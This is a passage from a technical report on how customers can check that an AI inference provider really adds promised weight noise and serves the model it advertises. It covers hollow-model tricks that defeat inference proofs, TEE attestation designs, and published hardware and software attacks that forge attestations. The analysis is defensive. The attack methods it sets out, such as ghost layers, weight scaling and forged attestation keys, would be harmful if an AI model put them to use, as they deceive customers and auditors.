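The right-hand side is built from two pairs of vectors. The difference between two trained matrices will usually need more than two, in which case no perturbed matrix can come from both. Someone who knew W₁ and W₂ and saw the perturbed weights could then tell with certainty which one the company had started from. A perturbation built from 16 pairs would still need less than 1% of the original random numbers, but the starting matrix could be identified in the same way whenever the difference needs more than 32 pairs.

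### Valid proofs about hollow models

Even a proof of the whole inference doesn't show that the committed weights are the ones the customer expected. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a company that advertises a large model, keeps the weights private and proves every answer. The company fills the large architecture with a much smaller model and "ghost weights" that have no effect on the result, then commits to all of these weights together.

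One of their two methods adds layers that pass their input through unchanged. This is easy in a language model because each layer adds its results to its input, so a layer changes nothing if the matrices that produce those results contain only zeros. The other method makes the model look wider. It might turn the activations (2, 1) into (2, 1, 2, 1), with weights that treat the copies separately. The server computes one copy and fills in the other.

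The company can then answer customers at the small model's running cost and still prove that the large architecture, with the committed weights, gives those answers. Each proof requires computation on the full architecture, but the company may need to produce proofs only for the requests that someone audits. Gong and colleagues stress that every statement the company proves is true, so this isn't a flaw in the proof system.

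Weight noise of the same absolute size everywhere would interfere with the attack. It would turn the zeros into small random numbers, so the empty layers would affect the answer and the server couldn't skip them. The extra layers would probably also make the answers worse. Rank-one noise would hinder the attack much less, since its effect takes little compute to calculate.

But the company could weaken noise of a fixed size with another trick, which is to scale up the weights. Gong and colleagues describe a standard type of language model that rescales its activations before each main calculation. If the company multiplies the embeddings by 1,000, along with every matrix that writes results back into the main stream of activations, the rescaling cancels the change and the model gives the same answers. Noise of 0.03 on a weight of 1.00 is a 3% change, but on a weight of 1,000 it is only 0.003%.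 The company could commit to these weights in advance, apply exactly the promised noise and prove everything honestly, yet the noise on those matrices would have almost no effect. Making the noise proportional to the typical weight in each matrix would prevent this, but a matrix of zeros would then get no noise, so the trick with empty layers would work again. A scheme could combine proportional noise with a fixed minimum. Nobody has tested either trick on a server with weight noise.

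Publishing the weights resolves most of these objections. Gong and colleagues exclude from their attack cases where the weights are public or the proof refers to a known reference model. With public weights, customers can recompute a commitment like Sable's, but FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so customers have nothing to compare it with.

For a closed model, an outside evaluator could test the model behind the commitment. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic sees for FlashProve, since evaluators could confirm that they had tested the same model customers get. A hollow model that passed demanding tests would be a capable small model, though customers might still be paying for a large one. Gong and colleagues say that behavioural tests might expose exaggerated size, but they didn't study how well such tests work. An evaluator of the randomising server would also need to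 measure the noise's effect. They could run the same prompts under many seeds and compare the spread of the logits with the spread expected from the advertised noise. Scaled-up weights would give too narrow a spread, and the company couldn't swap in unscaled weights for the test without changing its commitment.

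## Attestation and trusted execution

A server can avoid the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine that the operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code loaded into the TEE. A client who trusts the hardware and knows what that code does then has evidence of how the server produced an answer, without repeating the computation.

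### How a client checks a TEE

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. They encrypt its memory so that the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, cannot read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) also disables debugging tools, which could otherwise expose or change the data inside.

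For the randomising server, the exchange could work like this:

1. The machine starts a protected virtual machine and hashes its software as it loads. The hash is called the measurement.
2. The software generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The client sends a fresh random value. The software asks the hardware for a report and supplies a hash of that value and its own public key, which the hardware copies into the report.
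4. The hardware signs the report, including the measurement, with a key that the chip maker has certified.
5. The client checks the signature and the random value, compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expects, and encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The client's random value shows that the attestation report is new. The client should send a separate nonce for the VRF, and only after checking the report. If it used one value for both, the company could prepare several protected machines with different VRF keys and pick a machine after seeing that value.

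The public key in the report identifies the server that the report belongs to. Without it, a dishonest server could forward the client's random value (the nonce) to a genuine TEE elsewhere and pass off the resulting report as its own. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore calls designs weak if they put only a nonce in the report, and robust if they include data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same point about TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, where a valid identity and a valid attestation aren't enough if they belong to different machines.

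SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None stopped an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

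If a customer mainly wants to know which weights produced the answer, a simpler remedy is for the software in the TEE to sign the answer with its attested key. A diverted connection might still expose the prompt, but the machine receiving it couldn't produce the signature without that key.

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor that starts the virtual machine. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, such a GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, turns off debugging and performance counters, and produces its own attestation. If software on the main processor also has to handle the unencrypted data, both chips need a TEE, and the channel between them must be encrypted.

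It would be better for a server to add weight noise on the GPU, by sending it the 32-byte seed and having attested code there expand the seed into noise. Forming the noised weights W' on the main processor would mean encrypting and sending 14 gigabytes to the GPU for every request to a 7-billion-weight model. Models too large for one GPU also need protected connections between GPUs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave outside the scope of their design.

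### What the attestation has to cover

An attestation that covers the wrong parts of the server adds little to a VRF proof. Each item below rules out one way of departing from the promised procedure.

| What the evidence must fix | What the server could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The code that expands the seed and adds the noise, and the scale s | Load code that sets s to zero |
| The VRF public key and the code that builds the VRF's input | Use a seed it prefers |
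| A hash of the base weights W | Choose a base that cancels the noise, or load a smaller model |
| The path to the GPU | Form W' in the TEE, then run plain W on an unprotected GPU |
| A signature, made in the TEE, over the seed, weight hash, prompt and answer | Present an honest run's attestation with a different answer |

With all of these in place, attestation can distinguish an honest server from a lazy one even when both return the same text. In the two-weight example, both servers pick the same token under greedy selection, but the lazy server's code has a different hash. This works only if no setting that the code reads after launch can switch off the noise.

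A client also needs to know what code the attested hash stands for. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the company publishes its source code and an auditor compares the attested hash with the hash of a program built from that source. If the company keeps the code private, clients learn only that the same unknown program ran each time.

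### Modelwrap and the weights

Attesting the code doesn't fix the weights, because the hardware measures what the machine loads at launch and the server reads the weights from disk afterwards. A company could start the approved program and then give it a different file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, describes its own remedy, Modelwrap:

1. A tool downloads a specific version of the model, divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes the root of a Merkle tree over them.
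2. Tinfoil puts the root in the operating system's startup settings, which the hardware includes in the measurement.
3. When the inference program loads the model, the operating system checks every block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

The attestation covers the weights before they load because it covers the expected root and the code that enforces it. The inference program needs no changes. Tinfoil also considered checking a signature on the file after downloading it, but a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk between the check and the program's read.

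A 32-byte hash for every 4,096-byte block adds about 0.8% to the file, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. Tinfoil packages each version of a model once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte model. Checking these hashes made loading from a fast disk about 80% slower, but the checks end when the model is in memory, so they don't slow down the answers.

Anyone can recompute the root for a public model, but for a private model the root has the same limits as any other commitment to hidden weights.

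A server that randomises its weights would need more than Modelwrap, whose checks fix the original weights W on disk. The randomised weights W' exist only in memory and change with every request, so the client has to rely on the attested program to add the right noise and to offer no other way of changing the weights after they have loaded. The company could also no longer use unmodified inference software, since it would have to write the noise code and have it audited.

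### How much of the server belongs in the TEE

The smallest design puts only the VRF key in the TEE. *TEE-Bound VRF with Hardware-Agnostic Key Management* describes such a service from Phala, which runs programs in TEEs for its customers. A blockchain program that receives a random value checks that the response came from an attested TEE and that the VRF output is correct for the input. Neither check covers what anyone does with the value afterwards. In the running example, the TEE would send y to the company's ordinary servers, and the lazy server could still ignore it.

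Keeping the key in a TEE does solve a different problem, which is preventing anyone outside the TEE from predicting the noise. The company never sees the key, so it can't give it to anyone. Phala's version is somewhat weaker because it shares the underlying secret among several TEEs so that a replacement machine can recover the key within seconds of a crash. Customers have to trust all the machines that hold the secret.

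A larger design also puts the noise step in the TEE, which expands y, forms W' and sends it to an ordinary GPU. The attestation shows that the TEE made the right perturbed weights. But the company still has W and could run it on the GPU instead, so this design, like a certificate for W' without a proof of inference, doesn't show that the GPU ran W'.

The TEE could close the gap by using Freivalds' check on the GPU's matrix products after the GPU has returned its results for the whole answer. Multiplying a secret random row by each matrix takes about as many multiplications as processing one token, so checking a 1,000-token answer would need a small fraction of the model's matrix arithmetic. The TEE would also have to check the attention calculations and every other step that doesn't multiply by the weights. Unless the GPU used exact integer arithmetic, the TEE would have to allow for rounding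 error, and it might not be able to distinguish weak noise from that error.

Researchers have built many systems that split inference between a TEE and an untrusted GPU. In some, the TEE masks data with secret noise before the GPU sees it, then removes the effect of the noise from the result. Others hide test inputs with known answers among the real ones to catch a GPU that returns false results. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a setting in which a company puts its private model on a customer's device and worries that the customer will steal or tamper with it.

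The TEE can't compute the effect of entirely fresh noise without doing the multiplications it is meant to offload. The systems therefore prepare a small, fixed set of secret vectors at the start (ten in Soter) and mix them in new proportions each time. Saini and colleagues showed that this reuse breaks both kinds of protection. They recovered the secrets guarding one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and their attack also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-weight model. A related attack bypassed the hidden tests in Soter and another system, TSQP. Both attacks work even if the TEE is perfect, so better hardware wouldn't prevent them.

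The attack on hidden tests matters more for the running example, because the company already knows its own weights. If its GPU could recognise the TEE's test inputs, the GPU could process those correctly and run plain W on everything else. A designer might also take the same shortcut with weight noise, storing ten noise vectors and using y only to set their proportions, to avoid generating 7 billion values per request. The VRF proof would verify and the attested code would run as specified, but only ten numbers would change from one request to the next. An attacker who learned the ten vectors would have far less to guess than the company's description suggested.

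The largest design puts everything, including the GPU, inside the TEE. The attested code evaluates the VRF, adds the noise, runs the model and signs the answer, so the company has no opportunity to substitute the original weights W. If the hardware and the code are both sound, the signed answer proves that the noise was applied to the weights.

### What a VRF adds when everything runs in a TEE

A client who trusts the attested code to add the noise could also trust it to draw the noise from the chip's random number generator. The client then doesn't need the VRF to show that the seed is random, but the VRF still limits what the company can do by interrupting the machine or breaking into it.

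The company can always stop a virtual machine before the answer goes out and start it again. If the code draws fresh noise each time, every restart gives the company another draw. The company shouldn't be able to read the answers, but it may learn something from their length or timing. With a VRF, a retry with the same key, nonce and request id gets the same seed. The key therefore has to survive the restart, and Phala's method of recovering keys would be useful here.

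The VRF's uniqueness also holds if the TEE is broken. If a server draws its own noise, someone who stole its signing key could choose any noise and sign for it. With a VRF, a thief who had both the signing key and the VRF key still couldn't change the seed for a given request. The thief could skip the noise and sign a false record, but an auditor with the base weights could catch this by replaying the request with the only valid seed.

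### Faults in the hardware

Several recent attacks let an operator forge the evidence that a customer of the randomising server would rely on. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, which uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes, also requires control of the operating system, and defeats the latest protections from all three main chip makers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the verification process still rated as trusted. The researchers also used such keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE. A company with one of these keys could run plain W on an ordinary GPU and sign an attestation naming the honest code.

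*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The memory encryption in the TEEs that the researchers attacked hides data but doesn't show whether it is current. On Intel TDX, they replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one, and the rogue machine then passed attestation. An attacker has to visit the server once to install the device, which takes minutes, and can do the rest remotely.

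*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that leaves critical memory protections uninitialised when the machine starts. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestations then described the harmless software. In a separate test, they could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and needs an attached device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested one recent AMD processor and think two older generations may also be affected. AMD planned to send server makers a fix in December 2026.

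Skyfall, an attack made public in the same week, only reads data. *SKYFALL* (2026) traces the leak to data that protected machines leave in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had altered its software to pause at a convenient moment. A similar leak from the randomising server could be as damaging as a forgery, because the company could use the VRF key to predict the noise and the key that signs the answers to sign anything.

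Attacks like these matter here, even though they require physical access or control of the BIOS, because the suspect is the company that runs the server. People often discount them, which is reasonable for a bank that fears other customers of the same cloud provider. A company that owns its machines has all the access it needs, while one that rents them would need the provider's help for most of these attacks. *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch that a machine belongs to it, so a customer can insist on a machine in a data centre that the suspected company doesn't control. The customer must then trust the organisation to guard its machines.

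Stolen attestation keys also cast doubt on old records, since a thief can sign reports for runs that never happened. Public logs of attestations, which Miller describes as part of private inference, help if the company adds each entry at the time of the run, because a report forged later would be missing from the log.

### Faults in the software around the hardware

In November 2026, several companies that sell private inference disclosed security failures in which the TEE hardware seems to have worked correctly. None of the reports concerns skipped randomness, but some of the faults would also let a server skip the noise it is supposed to add.

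In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes putting canary tokens into two million prompts. These tokens are fake secrets that reveal when someone uses them. They exposed three breaches at companies that run models, as well as cases where settings meant to prevent prompt storage were ignored. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway dropped three providers in response and stopped listing 125 endpoints as retaining no data, some of them only as a precaution.

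Phala was apparently one of the three. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker also got through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Miller argues that the TEE should have prevented the breach if Phala had used it properly. A randomising server would need a measurement that ruled out such modes, because a setting that bypasses the TEE could also bypass the noise.

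Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier, different failure in June, when a bug in its cloud service let an attacker change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala says it fixed the bug and reversed the changes.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder used a flaw inside the TEE to run code on one of the company's servers through SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. On November 8, the intruder could have seen requests on that server, including confidential ones. The company acknowledges that a TEE "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

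Miller traces the flaw to SGLang's function for updating weights, which can execute data it receives as code. An administrator's password should have protected the function, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach it. The attestation wouldn't have revealed the intrusion, because it describes only the program at launch. A function that updates weights is especially dangerous for a randomising server, since anyone who can reach it may be able to replace the weights after Modelwrap's checks have finished. A dishonest company could deliberately leave it open and use it to switch off the noise.

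Public code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice such problems. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and reported in August that the control functions had no password. But it missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run code.

Four volunteer reviews, one of them by Miller, missed a flaw at another provider, Venice. Venice's service encrypts each answer to a key that the customer supplies, but the key is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so someone inside Venice could replace the key and read the answer. A company could also replace a VRF nonce sent the same way, which would let it try many nonces. The client would detect the change by checking that the signed record contains the nonce it sent.

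Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software stack behind these services, done in 2025. That makes the software a more urgent worry than the hardware for most customers, because the recent intruders needed no special equipment or access to a data centre.

### Why attestation is still attractive

A TEE avoids most of the extra computation of the alternatives because the server only has to run the model once. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as prefill, the stage in which a server processes the input text. With a TEE, the server still has to generate and apply the noise, and a GPU may run more slowly in its protected mode. Tinfoil's figures for loading a model don't cover that slowdown.

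The company can also keep its weights private, because the client sees only their hash. Nobody compares two runs of the model, so rounding differences don't matter, and the company can serve its usual floating-point version in batches of any size. Weak noise is no harder to attest than strong noise. Recomputation and the integer-based proofs each lack at least one of these advantages.

Song objects that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor, particularly its root keys, firmware and protection against side channels (leaks through timing, power use or memory traffic). Song also notes that attestation ties the scheme to particular GPUs and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a possible way around this hardware restriction, which is to attach a chip without its own protected mode to the main processor's TEE. That chip would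 give the customer no attestation of its own.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support Song's first objection. To fake a cryptographic proof, a company would have to find a flaw in the proof system or solve a problem that nobody is known to have solved. But it could fake an attestation on a vulnerable Intel server that it owned by following published designs and spending $159 on parts, far less than the price of one of the GPUs it might save by skipping the noise.
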